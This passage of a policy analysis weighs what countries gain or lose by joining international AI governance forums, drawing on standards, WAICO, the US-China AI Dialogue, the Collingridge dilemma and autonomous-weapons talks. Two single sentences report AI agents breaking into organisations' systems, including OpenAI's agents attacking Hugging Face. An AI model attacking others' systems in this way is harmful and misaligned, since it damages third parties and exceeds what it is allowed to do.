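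Eight of the 14 later members were EU states, including Spain, Poland and Sweden. Researchers could compare them with EU states that had not joined, such as Austria, Finland and Portugal. Both groups faced the same proposed AI Act, so EU law could not explain a difference between them. But this comparison would miss any harm the Partnership caused by encouraging the EU to regulate, because both groups would suffer it. To detect that harm, researchers would need the six later members outside the EU (Argentina, Brazil, Israel, Senegal, Serbia and Türkiye), a small and varied group.

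Researchers would also have to avoid adjusting the results for AI laws that countries passed after joining. Those laws are the main harm that critics fear, so adjusting for them would remove the effect the study set out to measure.

Even a careful version could detect only a large effect. Suppose growth in the number of new AI companies typically differs between similar countries by 15 percentage points (the standard deviation). With 14 members and 14 non-members, the standard error of the difference is 15 × √(1/14 + 1/14), or about 5.7 points. The effect would then have to be about 16 points or more for the study to have at least an 80% chance of detecting it. Four years of data might at best halve that to 8 points. In the example based on the GDPR, the expected loss from joining was about 1% of one kind of investment. A study of this size could rule out a very large loss but would probably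 miss one that small.

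## What does a country lose by staying out?

The records of seven countries cannot show that either joining a forum or staying out does harm. Supporters of the forums say an absent country has less influence over definitions and technical standards, learns less about risks and incidents, leaves rivals to write rules that its exporters must later meet, and loses goodwill in growing markets. How much it loses depends on what it could have changed by taking part.

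### Definitions and technical standards

The OECD's definition of an AI system, which now appears in the EU AI Act and the Council of Europe treaty, is the best evidence that a seat in a forum gives a country some influence. Governments outside the OECD had no vote on the definition, although it helps determine whether EU law covers their companies' software. But the influence is over wording, and nobody has measured what it is worth in sales.

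More money may depend on technical standards, which specify how to do things like test a model or label its output. In *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that countries that write standards keep an edge in world markets. They cite Chinese government figures showing that in 2025 China made 505 proposals to ISO and IEC, the two main international standards bodies, and tried to lead work on 285 standards. These figures count attempts rather than successes and include subjects other than AI. Wong and Fedasiuk acknowledge a debate over whether the figures reflect technical strength or a drive for volume.

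Better evidence comes from older technologies. Rudi Bekkers, René Bongard and Alessandro Nuvolari (2011) studied patents connected with a standard for third-generation mobile phones. An essential patent is one that every phone must use, so its owner can charge all the manufacturers. Whether a company claimed that its patent was essential depended more on the company's involvement in writing the standard than on the patent's technical merit. David Waguespack and Lee Fleming (2009) found that startups that took part in the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes internet standards, were more likely to go public or find a buyer.

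These findings suggest that taking part helps companies, but they probably overstate the benefit for AI. Strong companies can more easily spare engineers for committees, so some of the participants would have done well anyway. A standard for documenting or testing an AI system is also less likely to depend on patents than a phone standard, so the companies that help write it have less to charge for. No comparable measurement exists for AI standards.

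The two studies are also about companies on technical committees, and a government can skip a UN meeting without withdrawing its engineers from ISO. ANSI, an American organisation, took on the secretariat of the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI when it began in 2017. The United States would lose influence over standards if it neglected those committees, whether or not it took part in the Global Dialogue.

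Leading the work doesn't necessarily bring an advantage, either. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that China led the drafting of UN rules on automated driving, but every major car-making power backed them. Those powers presumably did not expect the rules to favour Chinese manufacturers much.

### Information about risks and incidents

Governments that stay away can still read most of what the forums produce. The UN Panel and the summits' scientific advisers publish their reports, and the OECD publishes companies' answers to its questions about risk. An absent government mainly misses what members tell each other in private, such as which tests proved useless or which official to call in an emergency.

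A country would lose more by staying out if a forum ran an alert system for AI incidents. At the Security Council in September 2026, Amodei proposed working toward one in stages. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), he wanted governments to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify one another's commitments, and finally a global alert system. A country outside such a system might learn of a dangerous model from the news. No forum runs one yet, so countries that stay out do not yet face this disadvantage.

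### Rules written by rivals

Wong and Fedasiuk make the strongest case that staying out will hurt exporters. They describe a Chinese standard under which developers sample 4,000 items from each source of training data and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and negative" information, which can include material that is merely inconvenient for the Communist Party. If other countries copied the standard, Chinese models would already comply. An American company would have to build a separate version for each market, stay out of those markets, or censor its product and accept the damage to its reputation. Google faced a similar choice in China, where it censored search results from 2006 and withdrew in 2010.

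Wong and Fedasiuk report that China has announced joint AI standards with Laos and Cambodia, and is translating its technical standards as a reference for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). But they do not name a country that has copied the training data test, or an American company that has lost a market because of such a test.

They also think Chinese rules spread mainly through infrastructure, which weakens the argument for attending meetings. Since 2017, Chinese companies have invested or won contracts worth more than $22 billion in digital infrastructure across 106 countries. A ministry that runs on Huawei equipment and takes advice from Chinese consultants may copy Chinese rules out of convenience. A competing offer of equipment and training might change that, but an American speech in Geneva would do little.

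A common rule written by a rival can even be cheaper to meet than separate rules in each country. Suppose a company earns $3 million a year in each of ten countries, and adapting its model to one set of rules costs $5 million a year. The company would lose money in every country that had its own rules, so it would leave all ten. If the countries shared one set, it would spend $5 million to earn $30 million. The high cost in Wong and Fedasiuk's example comes from the content of the rules, since hiring more engineers doesn't help a company that refuses to censor its model.

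### Goodwill in growing markets

In July 2026, China used the UN's AI for Good summit in Geneva to court countries that might buy or adopt its technology. Capelouto reported that Chinese officials and executives told ministers from countries such as Pakistan and Zambia how open models could help their economies. Microsoft, Google and Meta were well represented, but the heads of the leading American AI companies stayed away. Capelouto also noted the absence of Trump administration officials, though a White House adviser spoke at the Global Dialogue, held the same week.

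China's hospitality has not reliably led to sales. Tanzania's national fibre network came from Chinese companies and state loans, yet the head of its ICT Commission told Capelouto that "America leads the pack". His agency is developing a national AI model that local startups can combine with American or Chinese models. Cameroon is testing a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe. But institutions in Singapore and the Saudi oil company Aramco seem comfortable building on Chinese AI.

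The United States lost some goodwill in 2026 for reasons unrelated to forums. Capelouto thinks June's export controls on Anthropic's models strengthened other countries' wish for independence from American technology. Sending a bigger delegation to Geneva would not have restored access to the models.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's most ambitious bid for goodwill is a new forum of its own, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 with the UN Secretary-General present, but no major Western democracy joined. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) lists Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela among China's reported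 co-founders.

WAICO is an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, separate from the UN. It promises developing countries help with skills, data and computing power. At the conference, Xi announced cooperation centres with ASEAN and the African Union, and 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years for people from developing countries. Even if all the places went to China's 28 partners in WAICO, each country would get only about 36 a year, which could matter to a small ministry but not to a national workforce.

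Graylin, who attended the conference, thinks China wants to use WAICO to set standards and make members dependent on Chinese technology before the UN agrees anything binding. But he expects WAICO in practice to offer much the same help that the UN wants to provide through a proposed Global Fund for AI, so the two could work together. He therefore advises Western governments to seek observer status and join WAICO's technical work on testing.

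The specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* are unsure how successful China's offer will be. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls it a deliberate counterweight to Western-led bodies such as the Partnership. She finds it more attractive than most of China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance organisations, which did not do especially well, but she wants to see a broader range of countries sign before she believes it is gaining support. The editor Johanna Costigan says the offer is probably more persuasive in countries without leading AI laboratories, which is most of the world.

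Brazil and Serbia belong to both WAICO and the Partnership, so WAICO's 29 signatories have not all turned away from the West.

WAICO has had no visible effect on trade or standards yet. It is less than five months old, and in the summer Graylin was still waiting for its first work programme. Chinese models were already spreading abroad before the agreement because they are cheap and anyone can adapt them. Graylin and colleagues report that a growing share of Chinese AI companies' revenue comes from outside China, but this growth began too early for WAICO to have caused it. A future study could check whether members' purchases of Chinese AI services grow faster than those of similar non-members. It would need data from well before July 2026, since several founding members already had close ties to China.

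### Can a leading country set norms from outside?

A large country has other ways to influence AI rules. If its companies make the products everyone wants, their practices become the norm without a vote, and foreign regulators hesitate to drive them away. It can also form a coalition and choose the members. The United States did this with Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and chips to data centres.

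Capelouto credits Pax Silica with drawing in dozens of allies that want to rely less on China. It has also produced texts, including the Declaration on AI Opportunity and November's San Francisco Declaration. So the United States can gather a sizeable group behind a text it likes, with no risk that Russia will win a majority against it.

The coalition cannot easily decide how its partners govern AI. Britain signed the San Francisco Declaration two months after its prime minister promised to broker a global agreement on AI. Singapore signed it too, although its institutions have been willing to build on Chinese models. A government can cooperate with Washington over chips and disagree with it about model testing, and a supply-chain agreement covers little of what an American company must show a regulator in Jakarta or Brasília.

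Influence through market size also weakens when customers, including foreign ministries, can switch to alternatives. Delangue told the Security Council that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, his team used an open Chinese model for defence because the safeguards on closed American models blocked that use.

Pax Silica shows that a powerful country can replace a universal forum with a selective one for some purposes, but a country with no chips, leading models or large market to offer cannot.

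### The US-China AI Dialogue

The United States has also made an arrangement with its main rival. Asia Times (2026) notes that Reuters first reported plans for talks on 21 July, days after WAICO's launch. Chinese state media and commentators claimed that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. This explanation flatters China, and the timing alone does not confirm it.

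Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York in the week of 21 September and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. China's commerce ministry called this the first dialogue on AI between the two governments, though the Biden administration had held talks in Geneva in May 2024. On 24 September, shortly before he met Xi at the White House, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI as it was and that the Department of Justice was "our guardrail".

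The two governments announced the US-China AI Dialogue at the end of Xi's visit. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements side by side, and they are nearly identical, except that the American one uses the term "super intelligence". The governments promised to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a communication channel for AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the emphasis on regular contact between officials.

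On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and the next day Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI.

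| Subject | What the governments have said | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | Both agreed to discuss risks and benefits | Whether it can lead to joint rules |
| Incident channel | Both agreed to set one up | Who staffs it, and what follows an alert |
| Testing before release | Bessent expects an exchange of best practices | How much either side will reveal |
| Military AI | Bessent says both leaders want a human involved in major operations | How this would work in practice |

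The table has large gaps. Just before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information about who would answer an alert. Bessent is the main source for the military pledge. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the pledge would work.

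On the day he met Xi in Shenzhen, Trump again opposed global AI regulation, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That position is compatible with bilateral talks, in which no third country can outvote the United States, no secretariat can expand its own role, and either side can stop attending. His government evidently thinks talks about AI risk are worth having, so he seems to object to bodies that the United States does not control.

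The Dialogue also weakens the argument that forums give away secrets, since the administration has offered to exchange testing practices with China, the rival it worries about most. It presumably judged that warning of a serious incident was worth some disclosure, and the same reasoning could apply to a larger forum with similar limits.

So far, the talks have not required the United States to give up competitive measures. The Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent said afterwards that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best AI chip China could buy, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Two months is too short to rule out later concessions, particularly as the two leaders are due to meet again at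 the G20 summit in December.

China also did not have to choose between the UN and direct talks with the United States. When a reporter asked whether the Dialogue meant that Beijing was moving toward the American model, a foreign ministry spokesperson replied that the UN should remain the main channel and that China would also talk to the United States directly (Global Times, *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude*, 2026). China now takes part in the UN Dialogue, WAICO and bilateral talks, while the United States relies more on Pax Silica and the bilateral talks.

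Nothing announced so far about the arrangement obliges the American or Chinese government to warn another country, such as Kenya, if an American or Chinese model causes an incident there.

### Middle powers and developing countries

For most countries, absence from AI forums has not been a choice. In 2024 the UN advisory body that recommended the Panel and the Dialogue looked at seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD and G20 principles, the Partnership and the Bletchley Declaration. It found that 118 of the 193 UN member states, mostly developing countries, had joined none of them. Only the seven G7 members had joined them all.

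The figure of 118 describes the years before the UN created a forum for all countries. In July 2026, 163 countries were represented in Geneva, so at most about 30 member states were absent, and at least 88 or so of the 118 must have attended. But attending a two-day meeting gives a country much less influence than helping to draft the OECD Principles did.

These countries have less to lose from restraint than the United States. A country where no company trains frontier models loses nothing today from a limit on training them. It may also gain from safer imports and from being able to ask developers for information it could not obtain alone. But limits on open models, or on who may buy advanced chips, would hurt countries that depend on cheap imports. Roytburg reports that Pakistan, a founder of WAICO, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial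 of technology". A developing country can therefore have a competitive reason to attend, which is to argue against rules that would cut off its access to technology.

#### Influence through hosting

Middle powers can gain influence by bringing larger countries together. Japan did this when it launched the Hiroshima Process, and Britain hopes to do the same with its G20 presidency in 2027. Turobov (2026) argues in *Beyond the AI arms race* that ASEAN has more influence over AI governance than its technology would give it. ASEAN works with the United States on compatible standards, engages with China's governance proposals, and gets practical help from India with infrastructure and policy. It has not adopted any of the three countries' approaches. In 2022 the African Union asked Africans to write their own AI policies, and in 2024 it demanded that global mechanisms reflect the views of developing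 countries.

The argument builds on *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025), which analysed 327 documents on AI from APEC (a group of Pacific economies), ASEAN, the African Union and the G20. The researchers used a language model to help sort the documents by theme, then checked the quotations by hand. All four groups gave priority to the same ten themes, including education, work and climate, but proposed different ways to deal with them. On transparency, for example, APEC wants officials to approve AI-assisted decisions, whereas ASEAN wants citizens to know when AI affects a decision about them. Turobov and colleagues call this "functional equivalence", meaning different rules can do the same job, and conclude that countries can cooperate without identical laws.

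This is good evidence that governments worry about similar things but weak evidence of influence, because a document records what a group wanted, not whether anyone else changed course. Themes as broad as the digital economy would probably turn up in almost any collection of policy papers. The study also describes its four groups as a global majority that produces 62% of world GDP and rejects a choice between Washington and Beijing, but that percentage is APEC's share, and APEC includes both the United States and China.

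Different rules that serve the same purpose could still be expensive for exporters. A company selling in Bangkok and Lima might have to notify citizens in one and get an official's approval in the other. It would save money only if each government accepted the other's method, and governments need somewhere to negotiate that.

#### What a small country can gain

The most concrete benefits for poorer countries are help with skills and computing power. More than 20 states have nominated centres for the UN's capacity-building network, according to Graylin and colleagues. A country that stays out of both the UN and WAICO could miss training places worth far more to it than a role in drafting principles. However, the Global Fund for AI is still only a proposal, so the benefits may be smaller than the speeches suggest.

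Small countries, more than large ones, also risk adopting rules that don't suit their economies, because a government with few AI specialists may copy a forum's model rules instead of writing its own. Turobov and colleagues note, for example, that rules designed for formal companies would miss ASEAN's 117 million informal workers. Regional bodies can help, since neighbours with similar economies can share the work of adapting the rules and then speak together in larger forums.

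## Does it matter that the technology is still changing?

A government that accepts the case for joining a forum may still prefer to wait until AI is changing more slowly. Rules negotiated now could take effect after companies have stopped using the systems they cover. But waiting also has a drawback, which the British academic David Collingridge described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

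### The Collingridge dilemma

Collingridge argued that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about the harm and can still change the technology. Early on, they don't know enough about the harm, and by the time they do, too much depends on the technology for them to change it easily. "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen," he wrote. Technology Liberation Front (2018), a technology policy blog, connects this passage with the "pacing problem", the tendency of technology to move faster than law.

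Collingridge used the car as his example, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted the air pollution or the lead in petrol. By the time Collingridge was writing, the harm was obvious and change was very hard. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, adds a political reason why change becomes hard, which is that groups with an interest in keeping a technology form around it and obstruct later controls.

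Collingridge advised people to make decisions that are easy to correct, with mistakes they can discover quickly and undo cheaply, because he thought better forecasting was hopeless. According to Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), he found that technologies are hard to correct if they have long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure. The data centres behind frontier models have all four, so AI may become hard to change sooner than most software. Collingridge also saw competition between countries as an obstacle to correction, because rivals concentrate on improving one approach and stop looking for others.

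Croy has two good objections. First, keeping a decision correctable costs money, and early on nobody can tell how much is worth spending. Second, most technologies fall somewhere between complete ignorance and knowledge that comes too late. This is also true of AI. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues note in *Network architecture for global AI policy* (2025) that language models' skill at writing code surprised their developers, but that risks such as biased decisions, false content and stronger cyberattacks were already evident. Governments can therefore discuss some risks usefully now, even if they cannot foresee the rest.

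### What would count as mature?

Croy points out that Collingridge never said when a technology stops being new. A government that wants to wait for AI to mature could be waiting for any of several things.

If a country waited to join until AI models stopped improving, it couldn't be sure they had stopped until years later, because a plateau looks the same as a pause between two advances.

A country might wait to join until researchers know how AI affects the economy, but that research is slow. In 2025, seven years after enforcement of the GDPR began, economists were still revising their estimates of its effect on investment. With a similar delay for AI, each reliable result would describe models several generations old.

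A country might also wait for reliable tests of what a model can do. This is the most realistic of the three options, but a released model can still change. Kerry and colleagues call the models "moving targets", partly because other companies can train them further on their own data. Governments also compare testing methods partly in these forums, so a country that stayed away until the tests were ready would rely on others to develop them.

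A government that waits for the technology to mature could wait indefinitely unless it says in advance what would end the wait. This could be a date, or an event such as two countries' testing institutes getting the same results for the same model.

Constant change can also be a reason to start early. In *Building Blocks for AI Governance* (2023), political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, warned that new rules might be irrelevant within months or years. They advised governments to avoid inflexible rules and build institutions that can adapt their policies.

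### A worked example

A simple formula shows what the choice between joining now, joining later and staying out depends on. Suppose that joining a forum is worth

G − h × q × L

- G is the value of the influence and information that the country gains.
- h is the chance that the forum's text becomes a domestic rule.
- q is the chance that the rule is wrong and stays in place.
- L is the loss that such a rule would cause.

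Suppose G is 2, h is 0.2, q is 0.5 and L is 10. The expected loss is 0.2 × 0.5 × 10 = 1, so joining now is worth 2 − 1 = 1. If the country waits, it learns more about the technology and q falls to 0.3, which reduces the expected loss to 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.6. But others have written much of the text by then, so G falls to 0.8 and joining later is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Staying out is worth 0.

These numbers are invented. The table keeps them all the same except for h.

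| h | Join now | Join later | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The country should join now if h is below 0.4 and stay out if h is above 0.4. Joining later is never the best choice here, because waiting reduces the country's influence faster than it reduces the risk of a bad rule. Joining later could be best if influence faded more slowly. For example, if waiting reduced G only to 1.6, then at h = 0.3 joining later would be worth 0.7, compared with 0.5 for joining now.

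Japan, Singapore and India endorsed many of the same texts as EU countries and still regulated lightly, so h is probably low for governments that don't already want a strict law. The value of h should include only the amount by which joining raises the chance of a rule. If that were 5 percentage points, joining now would be worth 1.75.

A country with more to lose should be more cautious. If L is 40, as it might be for a country whose companies lead the field, joining now is worth −2 even at h = 0.2. American wariness is therefore defensible, but it is a poor guide for countries without frontier developers.

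The formula also shows why Collingridge preferred correctable decisions to better forecasts. A rule does lasting damage only if it is wrong and nobody repairs it. Waiting makes a mistake less likely, whereas a review clause or an expiry date makes a mistake easier to repair. Suppose a review clause halves q, to 0.25, without any delay. Even at h = 0.6, joining now would then be worth 0.5 instead of −1, minus whatever the reviews cost. (The formula leaves out the benefits of a good rule, and the harm that AI might do without one.)

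### A law drafted before ChatGPT

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act shows how quickly a rule can go out of date. It classified AI systems by use. ChatGPT came out 19 months later, while lawmakers were still negotiating. A general-purpose model did not fit the scheme because companies can build the same model into products for almost any use. According to Fudan University's *The EU AI Act's First Revision* (2026), ChatGPT and similar systems made the problem unavoidable, and the final 2024 text included separate duties for the models themselves.

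This strongly supports the first half of the dilemma. The Commission spent years preparing its proposal, yet did not provide for the kind of system that soon dominated the field. But the mistake probably did little harm, because three years of negotiations gave lawmakers time to correct it before the Act became law. If the EU had passed the draft in early 2022, the law would have needed an amendment almost immediately.

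The Act's first revision gives mixed evidence on how easily a government can correct a law once it is in force. The Commission proposed changes in November 2025, less than 16 months after the Act took effect, and the EU then postponed the high-risk duties. The law's substance was harder to change. The Commission also wanted to drop the duty to register certain systems that their providers judge not to be high-risk, and to make it easier to use sensitive personal data to detect bias. In March 2026 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, said the registration duty should stay. The Council and the European Parliament both insisted on a strict test for using sensitive data.

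Fudan University explains this resistance as a defence of the balance lawmakers worked hard to reach in 2024. Laws, like technologies, can therefore gain defenders. Those defenders may be right, since a duty that costs companies money may still protect people. But a government shouldn't assume it can easily remove a rule that turns out badly.

Starting later would have helped only partly. A draft begun in 2023 would have covered chatbots from the start, but it could easily have missed the AI agents that were breaking into other organisations' systems by 2026. The definition of AI that lawmakers borrowed from the OECD has aged better than the Commission's own, because it is broad enough to cover methods not yet invented. The OECD could also revise its text without changing anyone's legal duties.

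### Thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks on autonomous weapons show what can happen when powerful countries keep saying that it is too early for rules. These weapons can select and attack targets without human intervention. Governments first discussed them at the UN Human Rights Council in 2013 and have continued the talks in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. Its 128 parties decide by consensus.

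Human Rights Watch's *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020) records the positions of 97 countries, and Human Rights Watch (2021) updates some of them. The organisation campaigns for a ban, but it relies on governments' public statements. Breaking Defense (2023) obtained a detailed statement of the American position. The US government feared that a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving military technology in the countries that obeyed it. Critics raise the same worry about cheating in civilian AI. Le Poidevin interviewed the chair of the talks, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, for *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* (2026). AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) describes how the latest round ended.

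| Date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Australia calls a ban premature; Austria, Brazil and Chile propose negotiating a binding agreement | Human Rights Watch |
| 2019 | Russia and the United States call negotiations on a treaty premature | Human Rights Watch |
| 2021 | Israel, Russia and the United States still consider new international law premature | Human Rights Watch |
| March 2023 | The United States says it is "not the right time" to begin negotiating | Breaking Defense |
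| March 2026 | The chair warns that if governments wait, they may be "too late" | Le Poidevin |
| November 2026 | Governments agree to "elaborate" an international instrument over two years | AFP |

Over these years the technology moved from laboratories to battlefields. Le Poidevin mentions that semi-autonomous weapons with AI have been used in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. If the objection had been about timing, we would expect it to weaken as evidence from real wars accumulated, but it hardly did. According to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules in November 2026, but the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Some countries objected even to the word "negotiate", so the agreement says "elaborate". The agreement also leaves open whether the result will be binding.

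The word "premature" was probably in part a polite way to say no. Russia and the United States have also argued that existing law is sufficient, and that objection would apply no matter how mature the technology became.

The talks are fairly reassuring for a government worried about competitiveness. The United States and Russia took part while investing heavily in military AI, and more than a decade of meetings produced no binding rule. This is good evidence that talks don't inevitably lead to law. But the evidence applies mainly to forums that decide by consensus, and governments guard their freedom more closely in military matters than in most others.

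A veto in one forum also cannot stop other countries from writing a treaty elsewhere. Governments did this with landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and in den Bosch thinks some might do it with autonomous weapons. Countries that join such a treaty can also leave it, as several European countries recently left the landmine treaty because they feel threatened by Russia.

### Premature rules and premature talks

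Governments can usefully discuss a technology even when it is too early to write rules for it. A government that regrets attending a forum can stop sending officials, having lost some of their time and perhaps a little goodwill. This is close to Collingridge's idea of an easily corrected decision. Endorsing a text is harder to undo. Passing a statute is harder still, because the government has to persuade its legislature to change the law, and companies that have already paid to comply may prefer to keep it.

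Kerry and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution, make a similar distinction between kinds of international cooperation. They call attempts to consolidate AI governance in one place "premature and ill-suited" to such a new and complex technology, referring to proposals from the UN Secretary-General and OpenAI's founders for an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. They would presumably say the same of the global oversight body that 20 countries called for in September 2026.

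But they want more dialogue, spread across many overlapping forums. They compare this to the internet, which has no central governing body and can route information around a broken connection. If one forum stalls, others can carry on, and governments can see which approach works best. They trace the OECD Principles to a study Japan proposed to the G7 in 2016. A small group with similar interests could move quickly, and larger groups then took up its work. They expect less from bodies that include everyone, because rivals such as the United States and China agree on less.

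Kerry and colleagues' argument for a network of forums should appeal to a government that fears drift, because leaving one forum among many is much easier than leaving a single global regulator. But they organise regular dialogues on AI themselves and naturally think well of them. They also say little about the burden on small countries, which may not have enough specialists to follow the OECD, the UN, the summits and several standards committees at once.

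Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion from more pessimistic premises. They think competition between states, weak international institutions and disagreement about priorities make deep cooperation difficult, so they would strengthen the loose set of institutions that already exists.

Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, used "premature" in another sense in her *Foreign Affairs* essay *The Premature Quest for International AI Cooperation*. She wrote it at the end of 2023, just after the G7 had released its code of conduct and 28 countries had met at Bletchley. She argued that governments urgently needed to regulate AI and should start with laws at home. Kratsios worries that international talks will lead to national rules, whereas Schaake wanted national rules and worried that the talks were coming before them.

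Schaake's order, in which a government regulates at home first, would make drift less of a danger, because a government that already has its own law has less reason to import one. The EU followed this order with the Council of Europe treaty, which it will carry out through existing law. But regulating at home first does not help solve the Collingridge dilemma. The AI Act was a domestic law in this sense, and the EU still failed to anticipate general-purpose models when writing it. A small country with few AI specialists would probably find it even harder to write a good law without first hearing what others had tried.

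Waiting could also leave governments to write the rules during an emergency. Chatham House thinks that rivalry between the United States and China makes coordinated action unlikely, and that a lasting system of AI governance may emerge only in response to a crisis. A government that had stayed away until then would have to negotiate in a hurry while voters demanded rules, and it would know little about which ones other countries had tried. In the formula, h would rise sharply when the government had the least time to reduce q.
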